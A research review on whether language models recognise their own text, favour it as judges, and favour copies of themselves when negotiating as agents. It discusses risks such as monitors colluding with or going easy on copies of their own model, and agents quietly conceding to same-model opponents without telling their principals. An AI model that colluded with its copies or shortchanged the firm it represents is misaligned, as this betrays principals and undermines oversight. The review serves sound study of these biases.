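# Self-recognition and same-model favouritism in language models

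## The question and the terms it needs

Self-recognition is a language model's ability to tell its own text from text by another source when neither is labelled. Self-preference is the tendency of a model that grades texts to rate its own higher than their quality warrants. Same-model favouritism is the tendency of a model that acts for someone, for example as a negotiator, to treat another agent better because it believes they both run the same model, whether or not they do. Researchers came to the subject because developers rely on models to grade other models' work, and they worried that the grades might be biased. This led to a wider worry that if people and firms with opposed interests use copies of one model to act for them, the copies might go easier on each other than the people who deployed them would like.

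Suppose a water pump maker needs to buy 10,000 valves from a supplier. The pump maker will pay at most $100 a valve, the supplier will accept no less than $80, and neither knows the other's limit. Each firm uses an agent to negotiate, which is a program in which a language model reads the incoming messages, chooses a move and writes the reply. The firms chose their agents separately, and both agents happen to run the same model. Any price between $80 and $100 leaves both firms better off than no deal. Their combined gain is $200,000, and each $1 increase in the price moves $10,000 of it from the pump maker to the supplier.

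Each firm expects its agent to act roughly as a hired negotiator would, by keeping the firm's limit secret, pushing the price its way, checking the other side's claims and walking away from a bad offer. Neither firm needs its agent to lie or be rude. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, covers almost this case, with Claude negotiating for one person against an agent that works for another and may also be a copy of Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation". It warns in the same document that Claude's behaviour might not always match this intent.

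The agents would be favouring each other if each gave the other side something that its own firm would not have approved, and that it would not have given to an otherwise identical agent running a different model. The pump maker's agent might reveal that it can pay more than $90. The supplier's agent might volunteer that its warehouse is full. Either might accept a claim about delivery dates without checking it. Equal concessions on price cancel out, so if each agent concedes an extra $3, the price is the same as it would have been otherwise. The loss would then come from something else, such as an inspection clause that nobody asked for, or a contract with this supplier when a rival whose agent runs another model would have sold for less.

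A quick and friendly deal at $90 does not prove favouritism, because two copies of one model may both habitually split the difference and would do the same with anybody.

Current practice is already close to this case. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) puts a language model on each side of a supply contract and compares the value a firm's agent captures with what a theoretically rational negotiator would capture. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) uses a similar setup for consumer goods, with one agent for the shopper and one for the business. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five models play both buyer and seller against every model in the set, over the same 600 product listings, so five of the 25 pairings set a model against itself.

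In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each employee beforehand, and the answers went into separate instructions for that person's agent. In two of the four parallel runs of the market, every agent ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and no human stepped in once the bargaining had begun. The run that counted, in which goods actually changed hands, produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one deal, the buyer's agent said it was shopping for a present for itself, and the seller's agent replied with delight that the goods were going to "a fellow Claude". The exchange doesn't show that the seller's agent accepted a lower price because the buyer's agent was also Claude.

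### Model, instance, family and principal

A language model is a fixed set of numbers, its weights, together with the procedure that uses them to turn one text into probabilities for what comes next. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions and its own conversation. If θ stands for the weights and c for everything the instance has in front of it, the instance draws its reply y from a distribution

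p_θ(y | c).

The two agents in the valve negotiation share θ and differ in c. The pump maker's agent has the figure of $100 in its instructions and the task of buying cheaply, while the supplier's agent has the figure of $80 and the opposite task. They exchange only messages, and sharing weights does not let the pump maker's agent see the supplier's floor. Any leaning between them would have to come from what training put into those weights, including style, bargaining habits, and any dispositions the model has toward texts and agents like itself.

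A model family consists of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as two sizes or two successive versions. Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which interacted in the other two runs of Project Deal, belong to one family. A model and a copy that a firm has trained further on its own contracts are also, in effect, one family rather than one model, because the extra training changes the weights. The boundary matters for experiments because "self" can mean the same instance, the same family or AI systems at large. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) lists this choice among the things that can vary between studies.

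An instance's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The pump maker is one agent's principal, and the supplier is the other's. Anthropic uses the term slightly more broadly, for anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It counts itself among Claude's principals, along with the companies that build on the model and the people who use it. Under this definition, two Claude agents on opposite sides of a negotiation share Anthropic as a principal, but this gives neither firm any claim on the other's agent. An instance can also be another instance's principal. When one copy of Claude directs several others, its role is like an employer's, and it should treat what they send back as information rather than orders.

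### Models as judges

A judge is a language model asked to score or rank texts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two basic arrangements. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, it sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In either arrangement, the tester can also give the judge a reference solution, which helps with mathematics.

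The two formats have different weaknesses. Pairwise comparison scales poorly, since ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Scoring answers one at a time scales better, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and the scores may shift if the judge model changes. Judges in pairwise tests also tend to favour an answer for its position, often the first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. In their stricter version, Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the judge prefers the same answer both times.

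Some judges never receive a question at all. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied evaluators that score a text by how probable the underlying model finds it:

score(h) = Σₜ wₜ log p_θ(hₜ | h₍₍ₜ₎₎, S), where h₍₍ₜ₎₎ stands for the tokens before position t.

Here h is the text, hₜ its token (a word or piece of a word) at position t, S the source article or a human reference summary, and wₜ a weight that is normally the same for every token. A summary scores well if the model would have been likely to write it, so a judge of this type might favour the model's own output without any notion of authorship.

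Benchmarks are the best-known use of judges. MT-bench, introduced by Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 multi-turn questions, most of them open-ended and without a reference answer, and AlpacaEval 2.0 has a judge assess responses to 805 instructions. Developers also use judges in training. In reward modelling, a model scores outputs, and the model being trained learns to produce high-scoring outputs more often. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and ranks answers against written principles. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. A judge's bias distorts the rankings in a benchmark, and it can pass into the next model when the judge is used in training.

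Judges also review the work of agents. A developer that does not fully trust a capable model can have another model monitor its output and flag or rewrite whatever looks dangerous. St. Amand and colleagues worry that a monitor which recognises the output of another copy of itself might judge it too kindly or even collude with that copy.

Model judges can also be used for screening. Suppose that before any bargaining the pump maker invites written proposals for the valves, receives forty, and has a model cut them to five before a person reads any. The suppliers may well have used models to write their proposals, and some of those models will be the same as the judge.

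### Five effects that are easy to confuse

Call the pump maker's model A, and let B be a model from an unrelated developer. Five different things could then go wrong, or at least happen:

- Self-recognition: A sees two unsigned proposals, one by A and one by B, and when the question is which of them it wrote, it picks the right one more often than chance.
- Self-preference: when the question is which proposal is better, A picks its own, although experienced buyers find the two equally good.
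- The family effect: A gives a proposal by a smaller model from its own developer extra marks that it would not give to an equally good proposal by B.
- The shared taste for machine text: A prefers B's proposal to an equally good one that a sales manager wrote, and B and other models show the same preference.
- Same-model favouritism: A, now negotiating for the pump maker, accepts a higher price after a line in its instructions states that the supplier's agent also runs A.

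None of the behaviours in the list implies the next. A model can recognise its own text without preferring it, prefer its own text without favouring related models, and favour related models without favouring its own copies.

A model can recognise its own text without favouring it, because authorship and quality are separate questions. A might identify its own proposal every time and still mark it on the merits, or mark it down. A model can also favour its text without recognising it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes judges that in effect equate quality with the likelihood of the wording, and such a judge would prefer its own prose because it rates that wording as likely. For this reason Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define the two terms so that neither requires the other, and use "self" without claiming that a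 model has any idea of itself. A preference for quality can also be mistaken for recognition. If A claims authorship of whichever proposal seems better, it will appear to recognise its own text whenever its rivals write badly, even if it cannot.

A model that favours its own text does not necessarily favour text from other models in its family. A smaller or newer model from the same developer may write quite differently, and a judge that responds to familiar wording would then find little of it. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats favour within a family as a separate bias that goes beyond favour toward a model's own output.

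The taste for machine text can be hard to distinguish from the other preferences. Suppose A gives its own proposal 8 out of 10 and the sales manager's 6. Those scores could reflect self-preference. But if B also gives the proposals 8 and 6, the gap is not specific to A. Either both models favour machine-written text or A's proposal is better, and deciding which requires human assessors or another independent standard. If B instead gives both proposals 6, the extra two points are specific to A as a judge, and self-preference remains a possible explanation.

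Same-model favouritism is the least closely related to the other terms. It can arise from an identity label, which is a statement about which model wrote a text or runs an agent, even if the label is false. A model that cannot distinguish its own prose from others' might still favour an agent labelled as the same model. Another model might rate its own proposals highest in blind tests but ignore the label when it bargains. Inferring that a biased judge would also be a disloyal negotiator requires evidence that the agent detects who is on the other side, that this changes how it is disposed to act, and that the change persists despite instructions to get the best price for its principal.

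### How the subject arose

In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for the possibility that language models acting as judges favour their own answers. Some of the judges they tested seemed to do so, but they had little data and drew no firm conclusion. They also noted that it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, a difficulty that has persisted in later work. In November 2023 Liu and colleagues reported, from a systematic comparison on news summaries, that evaluators tended to give inflated scores to text from their own underlying models. Neither paper explained why, but in April 2024 Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it.

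## Whether models can recognise their own text

Self-recognition can explain favouritism only if models can recognise their own text, and researchers disagree about whether they can. Some models pick out their own text more often than chance, mainly when they see it next to another writer's text. But part of that success comes from choosing whichever text looks better.

### How a recognition test works

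Suppose a tester wants to know whether model A can recognise valve proposals it wrote. The tester gives the same request to A and to other writers, who may be people or models, and saves the proposals. Before showing any of them to A, the tester removes obvious clues to who wrote them. Panickssery and colleagues made punctuation and capital letters uniform and cut openings such as "Here are some highlights from the article." Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, threw out answers that named a model or its developer.

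The tester then shows A the texts in a new conversation. A has no record of writing them, so it can rely only on how they read. In the single-text format, the tester shows A one text and asks whether A wrote it. In the pairwise format, the tester shows A one of its own texts beside another writer's and asks which is A's. The tester shows each pair in both orders, as in judging.

A's accuracy means little until the tester compares it with what A would score without recognising anything. In the pairwise format, that is 50%. In the single-text format, it depends on the mix. Say the tester shows A 100 of its own proposals and 100 by model B. If A claims all 200, it is right about its own 100 and wrong about B's 100, so it scores 50%. It also scores 50% if it claims none. More generally, if A claims a share q of the texts regardless of who wrote them, then

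accuracy = ½ [q + (1 − q)] = ½.

To do better, A has to claim its own texts more often than B's. If it claims 60 of its own and 40 of B's, it is right about 120 of the 200, or 60%. When the mix is uneven, the tester can average the accuracy on A's texts and the accuracy on the others. Under this measure, called balanced accuracy, a model that claims everything still scores 50%.

### Early results

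Panickssery and colleagues used both formats on summaries of 2,000 news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model. Their main measure was the probability a model gave to the right option, averaged over both orders, so 0.5 is chance. In pairs, GPT-4 scored 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 scored 0.535 and 0.481, and Llama 2 scored 0.514 and 0.505. They wrote that all three models were over 50% accurate, but GPT-3.5's score on CNN/DailyMail contradicts this, and Llama 2 was barely above chance. They also reported an overall accuracy of 73.5% for GPT-4, slightly more than the average of its two scores.

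The order of the summaries had a large effect. On CNN/DailyMail, Llama 2 changed its answer almost every time the order was reversed, so it was choosing by position rather than by text. GPT-4 changed its answer on 38% of pairs, but it chose its own summary in both orders on 59.5% and the other summary in both orders on only 2.2%. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones.

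Recognition was weaker when the models saw one summary at a time. GPT-4 almost never identified a summary as its own, and its average confidence that it was the author stayed below 0.2 for every writer, itself included. Llama 2's confidence stayed between 0.71 and 0.73 for every writer. To correct for these tendencies, Panickssery and colleagues divided a model's confidence that it wrote its own summary by the sum of that confidence and its confidence that it wrote the other writer's. For example, a model that was 4% confident it wrote its own summary and 2% confident it wrote a person's would score 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.71 against human summaries, but only 0.53 against GPT-3.5's.

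Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) included a different task in the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The model continues the opening of a human-written text and later has to tell its continuation from the real one. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reuses the task with openings of 128 characters. In one version, the model sees the two continuations labelled as the work of two unnamed writers and has to say which writer it is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Laine and colleagues' results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. Success also depended on the wording of the prompt, according to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025).

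A model's ability to tell its own text from a person's is weak evidence of self-recognition, because the model could do it by noticing which text sounds machine-written. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that this small model could tell its texts from human ones in all four collections they used, and from other models' texts in three. But its texts were often longer than the others, and it was using length as a clue. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own texts from other models', though it could still tell its own from human ones.

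When shown one text at a time, the same model distinguished its own writing from human writing with 57.2% and 61.0% accuracy on the two news collections and 65.8% on text continuations. On a fourth collection, drawn from Wikipedia-based tasks, it scored 52.3%, which is not clearly better than chance. The base model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on all four. Ackerman and Panickssery take this as evidence that the chat model learned its own style during chat training. It may instead have learned how chat assistants in general write, which would explain why it could no longer tell its texts from other models' once they were all the same length.

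Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for an internal basis for the claims. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as it judged texts whose authorship it got right. The average difference between the activations for its own texts and for human ones gave them a direction v. They then changed the activations h in some layers to

h + a·v,

where a sets the strength and sign of the push. In the middle layers, a positive push could make the model claim every text, and a negative push could make it deny every text, whoever had written it. Applying the push only to the text the model was reading also changed its answers strongly. In an unrelated yes-or-no task, a positive push at the most effective layer had no effect, so the direction does more than make the model say yes. The experiment reveals a mechanism behind claims of authorship, but it says little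 about their accuracy, since the same push makes the model claim a stranger's text.

### The quality heuristic

Davidson and colleagues based their test on the security questions that companies use to check a customer's identity. Ten models each wrote 500 questions whose answers should help a model identify itself. All ten then answered a sample of the filtered questions without being told their purpose. Finally, each model had to pick its own answer out of two, three or five, giving more than 45,000 choices per model.

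Chance is 50% with two answers but 20% with five, so Davidson and colleagues needed a common scale. They assumed that a model gives each answer a score drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and picks the highest. The curve is centred on 0 for other models' answers and on X for the model's own. With two answers, this gives

accuracy = Φ(X/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If X is 0, the model is guessing. If X is large, it nearly always finds its own answer. If X is negative, it picks its own answer less often than it would by guessing.

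Several models picked out their own answers less often than chance. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so GPT-3.5 could tell them apart but usually claimed the wrong one. Across the ten models, weaker ones tended to claim answers by stronger ones, and stronger ones tended to claim their own. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred.

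St. Amand and colleagues call this habit the quality heuristic. Davidson and colleagues conjecture that it comes from training. Developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, so a model may treat any answer of that kind as one it would have written. On this account, if different developers' raters like similar answers, the developers' models would also agree about which answers to claim.

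Some models picked out their own answers more than 90% of the time on particular questions, often because those answers had distinctive openings or refusals. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began by explaining that, as an AI, it couldn't do what the user had asked. With answers of up to about 100 words, Llama 3 70B was right 88% of the time when refusals were present and 67% of the time when its answers had no such features. Claude 3 Opus scored 82% with distinctive openings and 62% without them. Both stayed above chance without these clues, but both are strong models, so the quality heuristic could account for much of their remaining success.

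St. Amand and colleagues tested the heuristic on a larger scale using ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers. For each comparison, they calculated the tested model's lead as its rating minus the other writer's. Accuracy rose with this lead in all four of their recognition formats. Within a given model and type of task, the lead explained 23% to 34% of the variance in accuracy.

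They also asked the models which text was better, in almost the same words they had used to ask about authorship. In pairwise comparisons, the two sets of answers were closely related, with R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the type of task. This is weaker evidence for the heuristic than the Arena ratings are, because a model that recognises its own text might rate it higher for that reason. The Arena ratings come from human votes, so a model's preference for its own text can't affect them.

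To see how much recognition remains when quality is equal, St. Amand and colleagues fitted

accuracy = α + β × rating lead,

with α standing for accuracy against an equally rated writer. When they showed the models pairs of texts inside a user's message, the average α was 0.599 and β was 0.15 per 100 rating points. A typical model would therefore score about 75% with a lead of 100 points, 60% against an equal, and 45% against a writer rated 100 points higher. Twenty-one of the 23 evaluator configurations had an α above 0.5. (A few models count twice because St. Amand and colleagues ran them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.) For 17 of the 23, the whole 95% interval was above 0.5.

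So the quality heuristic doesn't seem to explain everything. But a model's overall rating is only a rough guide to the quality of its text on a particular task, and two models with equal ratings may differ a lot at programming. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for correctness or for length, which had confounded the earlier work on Llama 3. Their intervals are probably too narrow, because the models judged many of the same rival texts. When they kept only pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other, some models still scored above chance, but too few comparisons remained for a firm conclusion.

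### Ten models near chance

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged, one text at a time, whether it had written each text, and also picked each text's author from a list of all ten models.

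In the yes-or-no task, a model could score 90% by always answering no, since nine texts in ten were by others. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never identified a text as their own. GLM identified nearly half of the texts as its own, and Gemini switched to mostly answering yes on the longer texts.

Bai and colleagues treat scores below 90% as evidence that the models don't recognise their own text, but a model with a little ability can easily score below 90%. Suppose a model claims 24 of its own 100 texts and 144 of the other 900. It is right about 780 of the 1,000 texts (24 + 756), or 78%. It still has some ability, because it claims 24% of its own texts and 16% of the others, which gives a balanced accuracy of 54%. Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's claims are right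 with how many of its own texts it finds. All of these were below 30%, but the model in the example would also score below 30%, at 18%. Their results rule out strong recognition in this format, but not weak recognition.

In the second task, the models named the right author 10.3% of the time in one set of texts and 10.9% in the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. They attributed 94.0% of the shorter texts and 97.7% of the longer ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of them. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author of a shorter text, and four did so for a longer one. Telling the models beforehand that one of the ten had written each text made little difference.

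The models' written reasoning suggests why. They often treated GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top models and credited them with the best writing, which is a form of the quality heuristic based on brand names. Bai and colleagues also asked the models who they were. Nine always named the right family, while GLM said it was Claude half the time. But models that knew their family did not always choose the right name from a list, and GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet. A model could fail this task because it doesn't know its own name, even if its text seems familiar to it.

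Some models may also avoid claiming authorship. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should say no because it was uncertain. Bai and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately trained commercial models not to recognise themselves, to avoid the appearance of self-consciousness. Their test can't distinguish a model that detects no difference between the texts from one that detects a difference but doesn't act on it.

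### Why the results conflict

St. Amand and colleagues argue that the earlier studies disagree mainly because they ran different tests. Laine and colleagues gave each model a pair of texts, one written by the model and one by a person. Bai and colleagues showed each model a single text at a time, written either by that model or by another one. St. Amand and colleagues compared such design choices directly by testing up to 21 models from seven developers on 250 prompts, which covered summaries of how-to articles, everyday chatbot requests, sensitive questions and programming problems.

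They varied where the text appeared in the conversation and whether it came alone or in a pair. In one arrangement, the tester pastes the text into a user's message. In the other, the tester inserts it as one of the model's earlier answers, then tells the model that another model's text may have replaced its own. The second arrangement matters when a monitor rewrites a model's output, because the rewritten text then appears in that model's history as its own.

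Models generally did better with pairs than with single texts, probably because a pair gives them more text to go on and lets them compare styles directly. Accuracy also varied more in pairs, as the quality heuristic would predict, with some models well below chance. Individual models responded very differently to the format, as the fitted accuracy against an equally rated writer shows:

| Model | Pair, user's message | Single text, user's message | Pair, model's earlier turns | Single text, model's earlier turn |
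|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% | 79.2% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2% | 52.6% | 69.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Average of all tested | 59.9% | 54.0% | 59.8% | 51.6% |

Qwen 3.0 80B scored among the best models at recognising its own text in a pairwise test, but near chance in a single-text test. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern when the text was in a user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when the pair appeared among its own earlier answers. Accuracy also depended on the type of task. Before any adjustment for ratings, Qwen 3.0 80B was right about 95% of the time on pairs of summaries. Claude Opus 4.1 did noticeably worse on programming problems when it reasoned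 step by step than when it answered directly.

This account fits the negative results of Bai and colleagues fairly well. The average for single texts in a user's message is 54%, the same as in the worked example above, where a model with slight recognition scored only 78% on the mix that Bai and colleagues used. The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Neither supports a general claim that language models recognise their own text, but some models do so moderately well in some formats. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could be better or worse. Training on the task can also raise recognition sharply, as Panickssery and colleagues found when they tested whether recognition is linked to self-preference.

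### Signals that models do not report

A model's answers about whether it wrote a text may understate how differently it processes its own writing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites earlier work showing that separate classifiers can identify which model wrote a text with high accuracy, so the text does contain clues to its author.

One possible clue is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which is usually lower for text the model wrote. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B Instruct's own texts had clearly lower perplexity than human ones in all four collections. Yet the model's answers about authorship were barely related to perplexity, with correlations of 0.16 at most. In most cases, it would have been more accurate if it had always chosen the text with lower perplexity as its own. Perplexity is not a reliable clue for every model. *LLM Self-Recognition*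 (2026) reports that, in a test on news summaries, human summaries mostly had lower perplexity for Ministral 3 8B than its own did when the original prompt was not included.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured something slightly different: how uncertain a model is about what comes next while it reads. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy was lower when models read their own text than when they read other models' text. This remained true when every model wrote and read under instructions to act as a pirate or a scientist. In Llama 3.1 70B, entropy was lowest when the model wrote and read as its usual assistant self, and it rose when the writing and reading personas differed. This could matter in a negotiation, where two copies of a model work under different instructions. The copies might find each other's messages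 less familiar than they would in a test where both have the same instructions.

These signals could in principle affect how a model behaves even if it can't identify who wrote a text. But a difference in entropy does not by itself mean that the model favours the writer.

### Long texts, close relatives and live conversation

The recognition tests mostly use short answers. Bai and colleagues' longest texts were about 500 words, and accuracy was lower on those than on the 100-word ones, partly because Gemini labelled many more of them as its own. A contract or a long exchange of emails would contain more clues, but St. Amand and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to much longer texts or to written reasoning. The tests also don't cover agents' actions, such as the size and timing of their offers or the way they use software. An agent might recognise a copy of itself by its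 bargaining habits even if the wording contained no clues.

It is also unclear how well a model can tell its own text from that of a closely related model. Davidson and colleagues compared the models' answers statistically and found that models from one family usually wrote alike, although Claude 3 Opus was an exception. Pairs with similar Arena ratings are the most useful for ruling out the quality heuristic, but they are more likely to come from the same developer. A low score on such pairs could mean that a model can't recognise its own style, or that both models share that style. An agent that couldn't tell its own text from a related model's might extend any favour for its copies to the rest of its family.

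Self-recognition could also cause problems in live conversation between agents. Davidson and colleagues give the example of two copies of the same lawyer representing opposite sides. If the copies recognised each other, one could predict its opponent's moves, try to work out what the opponent's client had told it, or go easier on the opponent without telling its own client. Negotiation differs from the recognition tests described above because the messages arrive one by one and nobody asks the model who wrote them.

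*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined 25 open-weight models and found that 13 represent their own messages in a conversation differently from other messages. This representation marks the model's role in the conversation. A copy of the model on the other side of the conversation has a different role, so the representation would not necessarily help an agent recognise the copy and might even make the copy seem like a different model.

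An agent with weak self-recognition would learn little from one message. Suppose one in ten of the agents it meets runs the same model, and it claims 24% of messages by copies and 16% of messages by others as its own, as in the earlier example. After it claims one message, the chance that the other agent is a copy rises from 10% to about 14%. If it claimed five messages in a row, and each were independent evidence, the chance would rise to about 46%. But messages from one agent tend to share a style, so five of them would probably be weaker evidence than that.

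An agent in a live conversation can also ask questions. Davidson and colleagues thought a series of well-chosen security questions could let some models recognise themselves with high accuracy, even though no single question worked well for most of the ten models. The pump maker's agent could ask the supplier's agent such questions during a discussion about valves. It could also ask which model the supplier's agent runs, but it would have to trust the answer.

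## How self-preference is measured and how large it is

A judge that ranks its own text first may be right. Suppose model A compares 100 of its own valve proposals with 100 by model B, pair by pair, and prefers its own in 70. If experienced buyers would also prefer A's proposal in 70 pairs, A has not favoured itself. If they would prefer it in only 55, A has given itself 15 wins too many, and if in 80, A has undervalued its own work.

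Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the problem as a formula. They assume that A's score for a text is the text's true quality plus a bias, so the probability that A prefers its own text is

P = σ(δ + b).

Here δ is how much better A's text really is, b is A's bias toward it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. A preference of 70% fits δ = 0.85 with b = 0. It fits δ = 0.20 with b = 0.65 equally well, and δ = 0.20 is the case where buyers prefer A's proposal 55% of the time. A's choices alone aren't enough to tell which is true, so every method of measuring self-preference needs another source of information about quality.

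### Gold judgments

One source is an independent judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 vote on each pair of answers, and treated the majority as the gold judgment. None of the three was under test. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers.

Subtracting the gold judges' preference rate can reverse a conclusion about which model favours itself. On general chatbot requests, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time. On the same pairs, Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, and the gold judges preferred them 54.5% of the time. Relative to the gold judges, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5 points. Comparing only the two models' rates would have made Qwen look slightly biased towards itself.

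Other models had much larger scores. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points. The chat version scored 0.2, so chat training does not necessarily make self-preference worse.

The method depends on the gold judges. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had people judge 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, the people preferred the larger model's answer in 63 pairs and the gold judges preferred it in 66. But the people and the gold judges agreed on only 74 of the pairs. Most of the disagreements cancelled out in the win rate, so gold judgments are more reliable for averages than for single cases. Even the averages would be misleading if the three gold models shared a preference that people don't have.

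Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores instead. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers, and three trained annotators scored every answer on criteria such as completeness and factual correctness. The nine models then scored the same answers. A model can't simply be compared with a person here, because one may be a more lenient marker than the other or spread its scores more widely. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

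judge's score = c + β × human score + γ × [1 if the answer is the judge's own, otherwise 0].

The constant c measures the judge's general leniency, β how closely its scores follow the human ones, and γ its self-preference. In the paper's example, c is zero, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own. The full regression also has terms for the criterion and for answers by related models.

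GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially on whether they stayed faithful to the prompt. The effects were around 0.02, when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. That is small, but about the same as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could affect which of them ranks higher.

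Noise in the human scores could produce some of this pattern. If the annotators' averages measure quality imperfectly, the regression corrects for only part of a strong model's advantage and counts the rest in γ as favouritism. The same error would understate a weak model's favouritism. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Noise could help explain the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured itself despite being older and weaker. The main findings also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from other language models, and when they removed the two weakest models.

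*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison with human preferences to seven languages, including English and Yoruba. The researchers collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers and tested whether a judge favoured answers from its own model or family more than both the annotators and unrelated judges did. It did in nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related writer that they could test. Because they count a model and its relatives together, the result does not separate self-preference from a preference for related models.

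### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used three tasks whose answers can be checked as right or wrong: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions about facts (MMLU) and short programming problems with automatic tests (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

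They focused on the problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, and calculated two figures:

- the legitimate share: of the times the judge chose its own answer, how often that answer was the right one;
- the harmful rate: of the times the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, how often the judge still chose its own.

On MATH500, the legitimate share was 96.6% for the largest Qwen model and 95.2% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the other two tasks, both models' shares were between 81% and 89%. So strong models usually preferred their own answers because the answers were right. But Qwen2.5 72B also usually preferred its own answer when it was wrong, with a harmful rate of 86% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

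The legitimate share and the harmful rate can both be high because they have different denominators. Say a judge and its rival disagree on 300 problems, and the judge is right on 285 of them. It chooses its own answer on 280 of those 285, and on 13 of the 15 where it is wrong. Its legitimate share is 280 of the 293 times it chose its own answer, or 96%. Its harmful rate is 13 out of 15, or 87%, although those 13 are only about 4% of its 300 verdicts.

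A high harmful rate is also weak evidence of favouritism. A model that gave a wrong answer to a problem may still judge that answer correct, and would then prefer it regardless of who wrote it. A judge that chose at random and never declared a tie would have a harmful rate of 50%.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, dealt with general leniency by comparing a judge's mistakes about its own work with its mistakes about other models' work. Their judges did not choose between answers. They decided whether an answer met each item in a list of requirements, known as a rubric. For answers that fail a requirement, the measure is

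ratio = share of its own failures the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures it passes.
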